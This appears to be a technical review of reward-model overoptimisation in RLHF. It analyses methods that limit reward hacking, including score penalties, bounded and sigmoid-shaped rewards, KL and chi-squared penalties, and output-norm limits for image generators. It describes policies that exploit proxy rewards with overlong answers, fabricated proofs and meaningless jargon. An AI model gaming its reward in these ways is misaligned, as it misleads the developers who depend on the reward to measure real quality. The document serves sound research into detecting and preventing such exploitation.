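Penalising extreme scores seems to make some reward models harder to exploit, but steadier hidden-state norms are probably not the main reason. In the study with the strongest case for norms, one penalty improved reward models slightly, but two losses that remove the incentive to keep widening score gaps gave no reliable benefit. The clearest gain came in another experiment, where penalising every score changed which responses the reward model ranked highest.

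### Measuring exploitation with a gold model

Overoptimised policies are often easy to recognise. Lambert lists repeated text, switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in extremely wrong answers. Measuring how the damage builds up is harder, because it takes many human judgements at every stage of training.

Gao and colleagues avoided that cost by using a reward model with 6 billion weights as the gold standard. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the response in each pair with the higher gold score as better. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion weights on up to 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

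They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so the policy's weights stay the same. Reinforcement learning changes the weights. In both cases they measured the distance from the initial policy as d = √KL. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The gold reward, set to zero for the initial policy, followed two different curves:

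best-of-n: gold reward = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (α − β · ln d)

Here α sets the early gains and β sets how fast they shrink, with separate values for each method. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 responses. Choosing among 22,000 gives d = 3 and a gold reward of 0.75, so the extra search makes the chosen responses worse. At d = 4 the gain is zero. Under the reinforcement learning curve, the gain reaches zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance instead of twice.

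Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β for both methods. More training comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

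Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Random error in the proxy does not by itself explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with a proxy score of s, the average gold score is

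s · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, a proxy score of 4 corresponds to an average gold score of 2. The proxy overstates the gain, but responses with higher proxy scores are still better on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers.

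Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the reward model's scores, so bounding hidden-state norms can reduce overoptimisation in best-of-n only by changing which responses the reward model ranks highest.

Hong and colleagues note that Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found a similar rise and fall in methods such as DPO, where the policy's own probabilities take the place of a reward model. This supports the general shape but not the exact equations. The gold model also leaves out one source of error, the difference between human labels and what people really want.

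### How a reward margin grows

Hong and colleagues investigated which part of a reward model produces its extreme scores. They started from the factorisation in the first section, r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ, where w is the head's weight vector and h is the final hidden state.

The norm of w hardly changes in training. Developers usually give it random starting values that make its norm about 1. For a pair with margin Δr and hidden states h₁ (preferred) and h₂ (rejected), the gradient on w has size

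σ(−Δr) · ‖h₁ − h₂‖, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Early in training, the two hidden states are close together, so this gradient is small. Later they move apart, but the gradient stays small because the margin Δr has also grown, and σ(−Δr) is only 0.007 at a margin of 5. Hong and colleagues trained four models from the Llama and Qwen families with four random seeds each, and the norm of w stayed near 1.

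The margin must therefore grow through the hidden states:

Δr ≈ ‖h₁ − h₂‖ · cos ψ_Δ

where ψ_Δ is the angle between w and the difference h₁ − h₂. In two models with 3 billion weights, the distance between paired hidden states rose throughout training, and a growing number of pairs lay very far apart. Hong and colleagues conclude that excessive spread in hidden-state norms is the main source of overoptimisation in reward models.

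The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion, because two hidden states can move far apart without either changing length. For example, two vectors of length 92 are 20 apart if their directions differ by about 12.5 degrees. In the plots for Llama-3.2-3B, the norms range only from about 91 to 93. The architecture should produce a narrow range, because Llama and Qwen models apply RMSNorm before the head, and the length can then vary only through the learned scale.

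Small differences in the length of h have little effect on the reward. If w has norm 1 and h has norm 92, a reward of 5 means the two vectors are about 86.9 degrees apart. Lengthening h by 2% raises the reward to 5.1, while turning it 3 degrees towards w raises it to 9.8. The norms vary more for Qwen2.5-3B, from about 174 to 186, but still by only about 7%. The spread in norms may therefore be a symptom of another change that training makes to the hidden states.

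### Five training losses

Hong and colleagues tested their explanation by comparing five losses. The plain loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The hinge loss stops increasing the margin once it reaches a set value m. The normalised loss divides the margin by the size of the two scores, adapting LogitNorm, which trains classifiers on direction alone. The margin-boosting loss adds terms that push preferred scores above zero and rejected scores below it. Batch sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR) adds a penalty on the squared average score in each batch.

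ArmoRM, a public reward model, supplied both the training labels and the correct answers in the tests. The training set held 51,200 pairs of responses written by 17 language models. The tests covered new pairs from the same prompts and models, responses to new prompts, responses from four new models, and responses from those four models to new prompts.

For the last three tests, the measure was Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings. It equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0.6 means that 80% are in the right order. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were:

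| Loss | Formula | Familiar (accuracy) | New prompts (τ) | New models (τ) | Both new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −ln σ(Δr) | 0.850 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.587 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − Δr) | 0.849 | 0.698 | 0.578 | 0.569 |
| Normalised | −ln σ(Δr / √(r₁² + r₂²)) | 0.827 | 0.661 | 0.530 | 0.528 |
| Margin-boosting | plain − ln σ(r₁) − ln σ(−r₂) | 0.845 | 0.686 | 0.560 | 0.556 |
| BSR | plain + λ · (average score)² | 0.854 | 0.720 | 0.599 | 0.611 |

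BSR came first in 15 of the 16 comparisons across four models and four tests, and was almost level with the plain loss in the other. The gains were small. When both the prompts and the models were new, the largest improvement was the one in the table, from 0.587 to 0.611, which means an extra 1.2% or so of the pairs were put in the right order. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, BSR never beat the plain loss by as much as 0.002.

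The results for the other three losses give mixed support to the norm-based explanation. Hong and colleagues predicted that boosting the margins would do harm, and the loss that boosts them did worse than the plain loss in all 16 comparisons. But if margin growth is the main problem, removing the incentive for it should help. The hinge loss does this most directly, since its gradient is zero once the margin exceeds m, yet it beat the plain loss in only 5 of the 16 comparisons. The normalised loss, which can't be reduced by scaling up both scores, came last in all 16.

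The normalised loss was not an entirely fair test. Its rescaled margin can never exceed √2, so the preference probability inside the loss cannot exceed 0.804, even when the model ranks a pair perfectly. LogitNorm avoids such a low ceiling with its constant τ, but Hong and colleagues' printed formula has no such constant. Their loss also rescales the scores rather than the hidden states. A more direct test would rescale every final hidden state in a plain reward model to the same length and check whether the model ranks unfamiliar responses better.

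### What the batch penalty acts on

The way BSR works is also unclear. In the preprint of May 2025, Hong and colleagues define the penalty as the square of the average score in a batch. If the batch holds B pairs and the average is r̄, the slope of this penalty with respect to any one score is

r̄ / B

This is the same for every response. But the preprint gives a slope of r / B, where r is the response's own score, and uses it to argue that BSR pulls back the most extreme scores hardest.

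The difference matters even in a small batch. If two pairs have scores of (6, −2) and (1, −1), the average score is 1 and the slope of the squared average is 0.5 for all four scores. If training could adjust each score separately, it would lower them all by the same amount, which would move the −2 further from zero and leave both margins unchanged. The preprint's slopes would be 3, −1, 0.5 and −0.5, which would pull every score towards zero and narrow both margins.

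Those slopes come from a different penalty, the sum of the squared scores divided by 2B. In the published abstract, Hong and colleagues describe making each batch's rewards sum to zero, which fits a penalty on the square of the average score. If the released code computes that version, the penalty has no direct effect on margins. It could still affect them indirectly, because all responses share the network's weights and a step that lowers the average changes some scores more than others.

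With BSR, the norms of the hidden states varied less, and their range was similar on familiar and unfamiliar data. Hong and colleagues also measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which the hidden states spread. Under the plain loss it was 23.3 on training data and 33.8 on unseen data, while with BSR it was 33.5 and 33.6. Multiplying every hidden state by the same factor would leave effective rank unchanged, so this result reflects the hidden states' directions more than their lengths. One reading is that the plain loss confined the training responses to fewer directions than new responses needed, and that BSR prevented this.

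### Larger models and the policies they trained

Hong and colleagues then applied BSR to a reward model with 8 billion weights and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies both the quality and the style of responses. In its easy comparisons, the better response has the more attractive style, and in the hard ones the worse response does.

With the strongest penalty tested, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on the hard comparisons but fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on the easy ones. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.0%. The simplest explanation is that the reward model relied less on style, which helped where style was misleading and hurt where it was informative. Relying less on style could still make the model harder to exploit, even without improving overall accuracy, because an optimiser can often improve style more easily than substance.

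The baseline was Skywork's released reward model. Hong and colleagues used the same preference data but did not retrain that model, so other differences in training could explain part of the change.

The effect on a policy trained against the reward model is a more important test. In a first experiment, they trained a policy with 1.5 billion weights against each of two 3-billion-weight reward models, one trained with the plain loss and the other with BSR. They used RLOO, which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. The policy trained with the BSR model agreed better with ArmoRM. Because ArmoRM had also labelled the reward models' training data, this result shows closer agreement with ArmoRM but not necessarily with people.

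In a second experiment, they trained a similar policy against the 8-billion-weight reward models. They used a weaker BSR penalty (λ = 0.001), at which hard accuracy on RM-Bench was 52.1%. They then tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares a policy's answers with reference answers. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.41% to 9.02%. The 7% gain in the paper's abstract is relative, and the absolute gain is 0.61 percentage points.

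Length changed much more. The average response shrank by 39%, from 2,180 to 1,337. This is promising, because policies often exploit a reward model by writing excessively long responses. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

The scale of the rewards may explain some of it, though. Both runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05, but the rewards plotted during training ran from about −11 to −5 for Skywork's model and stayed between about −1 and 1 for the BSR model. RLOO cancels any constant added to the rewards for all responses to a prompt, but not a difference in spread. If the reward gaps between responses were also about three times as large under Skywork's model, the same KL penalty restrained that policy only a third as much. The BSR policy might then have written shorter answers because it had moved less from its starting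 point. Comparing the two policies at equal KL divergence, or adjusting the KL coefficient to match the reward scales, would separate this effect from a real improvement in the reward model's rankings.

### Penalising every score

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, used a penalty that acts on each score. They trained reward models on web pages about mathematics, without any human labels. They split each text into an opening and a continuation, then treated the true continuation as the preferred response and continuations from elsewhere in the batch as rejected ones. The penalty they added to the Bradley–Terry loss was a constant c times the squared scores of the preferred and rejected responses.

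Unlike a penalty on the average, this one stops the margin from growing without limit. Suppose a pair has scores of Δr/2 and −Δr/2. The penalty is c · (Δr)²/2, and the total loss is lowest where

c · Δr = 1 / (1 + exp(Δr))

This is the same equation as for the one-weight network with a penalty on its weight, so the margin settles at a finite value.

Fan and colleagues tested the reward models with best-of-n selection. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 32 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the reward model chose one. With the penalty, accuracy rose with the number of solutions and then levelled off, whereas without it, accuracy peaked at a small number of solutions and eventually fell below that of choosing at random. The best accuracy without the penalty was 2.8 points higher than an untrained reward model's, compared with 5.2 or 5.4 points higher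 with the penalty (the paper gives both figures).

This is better evidence about exploitation than agreement with ArmoRM, because each problem has a known answer. The penalty must also have changed the rankings, since best-of-n ignores the scale of the scores. Fan and colleagues suggest that it removed spurious outliers, meaning poor solutions with very high scores. Such outliers do more damage as the search covers more solutions. If one solution in a hundred has a misleading score higher than every accurate score, 2% of searches over two solutions will include such an outlier, compared with 28% of searches over 32.

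Ordinary benchmark scores barely showed the difference. On RewardBench v2, which tests how well reward models pick the better response, the overall gain was 7.7 points with the penalty and 6.4 without. The model without the penalty had slightly higher peak gains in mathematics, safety and the remaining categories, so a developer who looked only at those categories could have chosen the model that failed under selection.

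The comparison covers one task and a modest amount of search, and web text gives much noisier preferences than human raters do. A penalty on large scores may help most with such data, where a large gap between two scores often reflects a chance feature of the text. Fan and colleagues did not measure hidden-state norms, so their result supports limiting scores but does not show whether the norms mattered.

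Developers of other reward models have not always kept such penalties. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tested a penalty on the squared sum of the preferred and rejected scores, with strengths from 0 to 0.1. Like BSR, this penalty leaves scores of 5 and −5 unpenalised. The final recipe uses no regularisation loss. Lambert notes that many regularisation methods in RLHF research have disappeared by the next model iteration, which is a reason to wait for independent replications of BSR.

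### Constraining what the hidden state contains

Limiting a hidden state's length does little to restrict what it represents. Two versions of a response can have hidden states of equal length and still receive very different scores, because the score depends strongly on direction. *reWordBench* (2025) describes a leading reward model that reversed its preference when only a few words of the input changed. Explicitly regularising the reward model during training made it more robust to such changes.

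Another approach is to keep the hidden state useful for a second task. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, gave the reward model two heads that read the same hidden states. One predicts the reward and the other predicts text, so the text loss rises if fitting the preferences makes the hidden states worse for modelling language. They derived the text loss by considering a reward model trained against an adversarial policy, which searches for the model's weaknesses. In their experiments, an ordinary supervised loss on text helped more than a DPO loss. The method does not cap the length of the hidden state.

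The second task can also be another form of scoring. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* trains one head on comparisons and another on ratings of several qualities, using a shared representation. The paper reports that the rating task makes the comparison head harder to exploit on unfamiliar data. Ratings also give training a finite target, so pushing scores ever higher does not improve the fit.

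Miao and colleagues (2024) restrict the representation itself in InfoRM, a reward model with an information bottleneck. The network turns each response into a random code, and the head computes the reward from that code. Training rewards the code for predicting preferences and charges it for carrying other information about the response. In the standard version of this technique, each entry of the code is a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and variance s², and the charge per entry is

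½ · (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and s² = 1, in which case the code carries no information. It grows with the squared length of the average code, so an information bottleneck discourages large norms. But it also penalises precision. With μ = 0, reducing s² from 1 to 0.01 adds about 1.8 to the penalty without lengthening the average code. If the method works, its benefit may therefore come from discarding misleading details, such as length or style, rather than from the smaller norm. It can discard these details only if the preference labels don't favour them. Miao and colleagues also found that overoptimised responses tended to appear as outliers among the codes, which offers a way to detect exploitation.

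Bayesian reward models address uncertainty more directly. In the 2026 work on steerable Bayesian reward models, the loss is lowest at a finite margin. A Bayesian head can also show which directions in the hidden state the training data covered poorly. If the head's weights have mean μ and covariance Σ, the reward for a hidden state h has mean μ·h and standard deviation √(hᵀΣh).

Suppose the weights of a Bayesian reward head have mean μ = (1, 1). Their variance is 0.01 in the first direction, which the training data covered well, and 1 in the second, which it barely covered. A response with hidden state (4, 0) gets a reward of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.4, while one with hidden state (0, 5) gets a reward of 5 with a standard deviation of 5. An ordinary reward model scores the second response higher. Limiting hidden states to length 4 only makes the two rewards equal, whereas the Bayesian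 head's standard deviations show that the second reward is much less certain.

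## Does bounding the reward or the output stop overoptimisation?

Bounding the reward can delay overoptimisation but doesn't reliably stop it. Combined with a strong KL penalty, a bounded reward limits how much more likely training can make any response. With penalties as weak as those in some recent experiments, this limit is too loose to matter, and some policies learned to exploit bounded rewards. The results depended more on how steeply the reward rose where the reward model was unreliable than on the bound itself. In image generators, limiting the size of the network's output during training reduced some side effects of optimisation and barely lowered the reward.

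### What a bounded reward guarantees

Suppose every response y gets a reward r(y) between 0 and 1. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) proves this formula with costs in place of rewards. It follows from rewriting the training objective as

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

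Only the last term depends on the policy π, and it is zero when π equals π\*.

No reward is below 0, so Z is at least 1. No reward is above 1, so exp(r/β) is at most exp(1/β). Together these give

π\*(y) ≤ exp(1/β) · π_ref(y)

Because this limit holds for each response, it also holds for any set of responses, such as all those that contain an invented citation. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) considers rewards between 0 and B, for which the factor is exp(B/β). *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) bases part of its analysis on policies that obey such a limit.

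The table shows the limit for several values of β. The last column applies when the rare outcome earns 1 and everything else earns 0.

| β | Largest factor | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 99.8% |

Like the ceiling on confidence in an earlier section, this limit goes from strict to useless over a narrow range.

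The guarantee also applies only to the exact optimum, which real training doesn't reach. Suppose β = 1, and half of the reference model's responses earn 1 while the other half earn 0. The optimal policy beats the reference model on the training objective by only 0.12. Now take a response that the reference model gives a probability of one in a million. A policy could raise that probability to 1.5% and still match the reference model on the objective, although the optimal policy would give the response at most 0.0003%.

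Even at the optimum, the limit doesn't determine which responses become more likely. Wang and colleagues point out that an evaluator compresses many qualities into one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same. Suppose a reference model writes valid proofs 1% of the time, convincing fabrications 4% of the time, and obvious failures otherwise. If valid proofs and convincing fabrications both earn 1 and failures earn 0, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 writes valid proofs 20% of the time and fabrications 80% of the time. The reward stays within its bound and the policy stays within the limit, but fabrications are twenty times as common as in the reference model.

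### Rare, enormous rewards

Without a bound on the reward, a KL penalty can fail completely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can happen when the rewards of the reference model's responses are heavy-tailed. This means that the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential:

exp(ax) · P(reward > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every a > 0

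Suppose the reference model produces an exploit with score s with probability 1/s³, which is a heavy tail. A new policy chooses that exploit with probability 10/s and otherwise behaves like the reference model. This adds about 10 to the average reward, whatever the value of s. The table compares the KL divergence with that for a light tail, where the exploit's original probability is exp(−s):

| Exploit's score | New probability | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
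|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can raise its average reward by 10 with almost no divergence from the reference model, by using rarer and more extreme exploits. It then behaves like the reference model 99.999% of the time, so its true quality hardly changes. The same construction can raise the average reward by any amount. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, and extend the proof to language models whose reward depends only on the finished text.

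With light tails, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average reward. Kwa and colleagues also consider a proxy that equals true quality plus an independent error. They prove that if true quality and the error both have light tails, and true quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality rises without limit as β approaches zero.

Bounding each response's reward removes the catastrophic case. An exploit with a raw score of 1,000,000 then counts as at most 1, so choosing it 0.001% of the time adds no more than 0.00001 to the average reward. The bound has to apply to each response. If training instead maximised a bounded function of the average reward, a rare response with an enormous score could still bring that function close to its maximum with almost no KL divergence from the reference model. Kwa and colleagues argue that every near-optimal policy would then have roughly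 the same true quality as the reference model.

A bound can also make the reward less accurate. In share trading, for example, a few huge gains and losses matter a great deal. If a trading agent's reward cannot go below −1, losing 1 and losing 1,000 count the same, and the agent has no reason to avoid the larger loss. Clipping seems to do little harm in other settings, such as Atari video games, where researchers routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1 when training agents.

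Existing reward models may not need protection from heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with one of them, Starling 7B. The score distributions mostly looked close to normal, and therefore light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with high Starling scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added only about 0.02 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.4. A stronger search might find more extreme scores.

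Experiments by Gao and colleagues showed that overoptimisation occurs anyway. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the proxy's errors depend on true quality. In their example, true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but its standard deviation is 2 for responses with quality between −1 and 1, and there is no error for the rest. Almost all responses with very high scores then come from this middle range and have large positive errors, so their true quality is rarely above 1, however high the score. This happens even though all the tails are light. A bound on the reward would therefore prevent the failure caused by heavy tails, which nobody has clearly observed in language models, but not the overoptimisation that researchers do observe.

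Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty itself is the weakness. Even when the true reward is bounded, as their analysis assumes, a policy can drift towards responses that the preference data barely cover, where the learned reward is unreliable. They propose a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference model's responses. It grows much faster than KL when a rare response becomes common. If a policy raises the probability of a response from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is 0.08 and the χ² divergence is about 100.

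The choice of penalty also changes what a bounded reward guarantees. With half the χ² divergence as the penalty and rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy satisfies

π\*(y) ≤ (1 + 1/β) · π_ref(y)

At β = 0.1, the largest factor is 11, compared with 22,026 under KL. Huang and colleagues combine the two penalties by changing one line of DPO, and prove that the resulting policy can compete with any policy that the preference data cover well.

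### Turning scores into preferences

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested bounded rewards in training. Their method, Preference as Reward, compares a response's score r with the score r_ref of a response that the reference model gave to the same prompt:

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

This function, the sigmoid, gives the Bradley–Terry probability that the new response is better than the reference response. A response that ties with the reference gets a reward of 0.5. Scoring 5 points higher raises the reward to 0.993, and scoring 10 points higher raises it to 0.99995, so the second 5 points add only 0.007. By default, the method averages this reward over ten reference responses, but using one worked about as well.

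The sigmoid is an increasing function, so applying it to the reward doesn't change which response to a prompt scores highest. Any benefit must come from changing how strongly training reinforces each response.

Fu and colleagues mainly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a critic alongside the policy to predict the return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come. They suggest that large rewards make returns vary too much for the critic to predict well, which then leads to erratic changes in the policy. Their theorem says that if the reward at every token, including its KL term, lies between −1 and 1, then

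Var(return) ≤ 1 / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. The return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) in size, and a quantity confined to an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4.

The theorem's limit is very loose, allowing a variance of one million at the γ of 0.999 used in the experiments. The shaped reward arrives only at the last token and lies between 0 and 1, so by the same rule it contributes at most 0.25 to the variance. The theorem applies equally to any other reward in that range, so it gives no reason to prefer the sigmoid over another bound.

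In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, on roughly 33,000 prompts. They compared each trained policy with the model it started from on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and win rates adjusted for length. These are the results for the methods that transform the reward:

| Reward | Limits | Win rate | Average length |
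|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 50.0% | 899 |
| Unshaped | none | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardised | none | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped | one standard deviation either side of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | upper limit only | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Min-max | running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid | 0 and 1 | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Training on the unshaped reward ruined the policy. In one example, the policy answered a request for presentation slides with a meaningless string of aerospace and technical terms. Adding L2 regularisation to the reward model's training, while leaving the reward unshaped, did not prevent the failure, and the resulting policy had a win rate of 0.0%.

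### Why clipping failed

Clipping also bounds the reward, but it failed completely, most likely because its limits moved with the policy. Suppose rewards start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the ceiling is 1. If the policy learns to score 5 on average with the same spread, the ceiling rises to 6. An exploit that scores 5 would have been clipped to 1 at the start, but now it receives the full 5. The policy's average reward can therefore keep rising, because this kind of clipping only limits how far a response's reward can differ from recent ones.

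Other runs by Fu and colleagues support this explanation. When they capped the reward at a fixed value such as 5, exploitation fell, and lower caps reduced it more.

Min-max scaling also uses running statistics. It subtracts the lowest reward so far and divides by the range so far, which can only widen. If rewards have run from −5 to 5, a gap of 1 between two responses becomes 0.1 after scaling. Once an exploit scores 15, the same gap becomes 0.05. High scores therefore weaken the incentive to increase the reward further, whereas under clipping they raise the upper limit on the reward. But when Fu and colleagues extended training to a second pass through the data, the win rate declined under min-max scaling, while it stayed high under the sigmoid.

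The guarantee from the start of this section cannot explain the sigmoid's success. The KL coefficient was 0.005, so a reward between 0 and 1 allows the optimal policy to make a response exp(200) times as likely, a number with 87 digits. Another function with the same limits of 0 and 1 also did worse. It was a steeper sigmoid, centred 3 points above the reference response:

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−3(r − r_ref − 3)))

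With this reward, the policy learned slowly at first and exploited the reward model later in training.

The reward model's accuracy may explain this. Fu and colleagues compared its preferences with DeepSeek-V3's judgements and found that the two agreed fairly well up to a preference of about 0.8. Above that, preference strength was a less reliable guide to real quality. A preference of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of 1.39 points, where the ordinary sigmoid has a slope of 0.16. Its slope falls to 0.05 at a lead of 3. The shifted version's slope rises from 0.02 to 0.75 between the same two leads, so it concentrates the incentive where the reward model is least reliable. The risk of overoptimisation depends on how much extra reward the policy can gain in that region, which a bound alone doesn't determine.

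The comparison has the same weakness as the experiments by Hong and colleagues. The sigmoid's slope is never more than a quarter, so the function shrinks every reward gap to at most a quarter of its original size. This has a similar effect to making the KL penalty at least four times as strong. In separate runs, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Some of the sigmoid's advantage may therefore come from a stronger effective penalty.

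### Where the sigmoid helped less

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison between the sigmoid and the unshaped reward on four base models, with a different dataset and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO with the unshaped reward, the win rate of Gemma2-9B fell to zero and that of Llama3.1-8B also collapsed. The sigmoid prevented both failures but made little difference to Qwen3-4B-Base, which was stable either way. Two of the researchers also judged 200 pairs of responses and preferred the trained policy in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.

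Sigmoid shaping helped less under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. With Llama3.1-8B, the win rate under the unshaped reward fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while the proxy reward kept rising. The sigmoid policy showed the same pattern but ended near 0.62. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the unshaped reward did slightly better than the sigmoid, at 0.84 against 0.81. These results support Fu and colleagues' view that a steadier critic is an important source of the benefit.

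GRPO may also cancel part of the bound's effect. It samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Two responses with sigmoid rewards of 0.9933 and 0.9999 become −1 and 1, just as rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 would. The flattening near the ceiling then no longer weakens the incentive to push the reward higher. The same problem would affect any bounded reward in a method that rescales rewards to a standard spread.

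Fu and colleagues describe the main benefit as a longer period in which a developer can stop training and still get a good model. The sigmoid made the best version of the policy during training easier to find, because the reward curve levelled off while the win rate was still high, but it did little to improve that version.

### Limiting the output of image generators

A developer can also bound the network's output and leave the reward unchanged. *NormGuard* (Pan, Pang et al., 2026) does this for flow-matching image generators, which turn random noise into an image over a series of steps. At each step the network outputs a velocity, a vector that determines the direction and speed of the change.

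Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to score higher on PickScore, a reward model of human preferences between images. With each of three training methods, the norm of the velocity rose 5–15% above the original model's. The images also had exaggerated contrast, over-sharp edges and unnatural colours.

A short calculation links the two effects. Let ε be the initial noise, x the finished image in the model's internal coding, and D = ε − x the total displacement between them. If every velocity becomes longer by a fraction δ and keeps its direction, the new image is

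x′ = ε − (1 + δ)D = (1 + δ)x − δε

Since the noise is almost uncorrelated with the image, the average squared length grows by about 2δ:

E‖x′‖² ≈ (1 + 2δ) · E‖x‖²

A 10% increase in velocity therefore adds about 20% to the average squared length, which Pan and colleagues call energy. This is an idealisation, because changing an early step also changes the input to every later one. They checked this in the finished images by measuring how much brightness varied within each one. Fine-tuning raised this variance by 24% in one setting and 46% in another.

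Shrinking each velocity back to the original model's norm during image generation did not fix overoptimisation after reinforcement learning. Across six settings, the reward changed by between −0.008 and +0.001, and the images still had over-sharp edges and unnatural lighting. The same correction does work for classifier-free guidance, which lengthens velocities during generation to make images follow the prompt more closely. Pan and colleagues conclude that the rest of the network had adapted to the longer velocities during reinforcement learning, so correcting the norm afterwards disrupted how its parts worked together.

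They therefore added a penalty during training:

λ · max(0, (‖v‖² − ‖v_ref‖²) / ‖v_ref‖²)

Here v is the current velocity, v_ref is the original model's velocity for the same input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0.21λ when v is 10% longer than v_ref, and zero when v is shorter than v_ref. The limit varies with the input, and the penalty does not restrict the direction of v.

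Pan and colleagues tested this in seven settings with two image generators, and two vision-language models preferred the results of training with the penalty in all seven. For Stable Diffusion with one of the training methods, GPT-4.1 preferred the penalised version in 67% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 30%. A synthetic-image detector also rated the penalised images more realistic in six settings. The reward barely changed, with PickScore differences between −0.003 and +0.011. Stopping the ordinary training earlier did not match these results. The penalty also made images more realistic when combined with a KL penalty.

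This is good evidence that an output bound can reduce damage that the reward model does not penalise. It is weaker evidence about features that the reward model scores highly. Pan and colleagues estimated how slightly lengthening the velocities would change the reward in 6,400 generated images. The effect was positive for some and negative for others, and averaged close to zero. The longer velocities were therefore mostly a side effect of training, and Pan and colleagues leave their cause as an open question. If a reward model consistently gave higher scores to images with some flaw, such as excessive contrast, training could still produce that flaw by changing the direction of the velocities.

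### Limiting sharpness instead of size

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, limit how sharply the reward changes. Their training objective is

average reward − γ · ‖gradient of the average reward‖²

where the gradient is taken with respect to the policy's weights and γ now sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training away from steep regions and towards broad plateaus, where small changes in the weights hardly affect the reward.

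Their argument is that exploits often lie on narrow peaks. Suppose the true reward has Lipschitz constant L, so two responses a distance δ apart differ in true reward by at most Lδ. If the proxy gives them scores that differ by more than K, and K is larger than Lδ, the proxy must be wrong about the size of the gap. If a share P of the policy's response pairs are like this, the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

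2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

where σ is the sigmoid. A bounded reward can still have such peaks. A proxy that jumps from 0 to 1 when a response gains one pair of brackets stays within its limits but is as sharp as the bound allows.

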